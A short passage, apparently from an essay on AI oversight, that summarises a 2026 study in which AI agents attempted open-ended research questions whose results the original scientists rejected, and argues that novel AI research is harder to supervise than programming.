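Research is harder to supervise than programming for this reason. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished studies and asked the scientists behind those studies to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists rejected both pieces of work. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

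Two cases can't show how often AI research is good enough, and the scientists may have preferred their own approach. But they were unusually qualified to judge the AI's work, because they had already worked on the same questions and knew what a good answer had to address. A supervisor who asks an AI system to investigate something nobody has studied will have no earlier work of their own to compare the results with.
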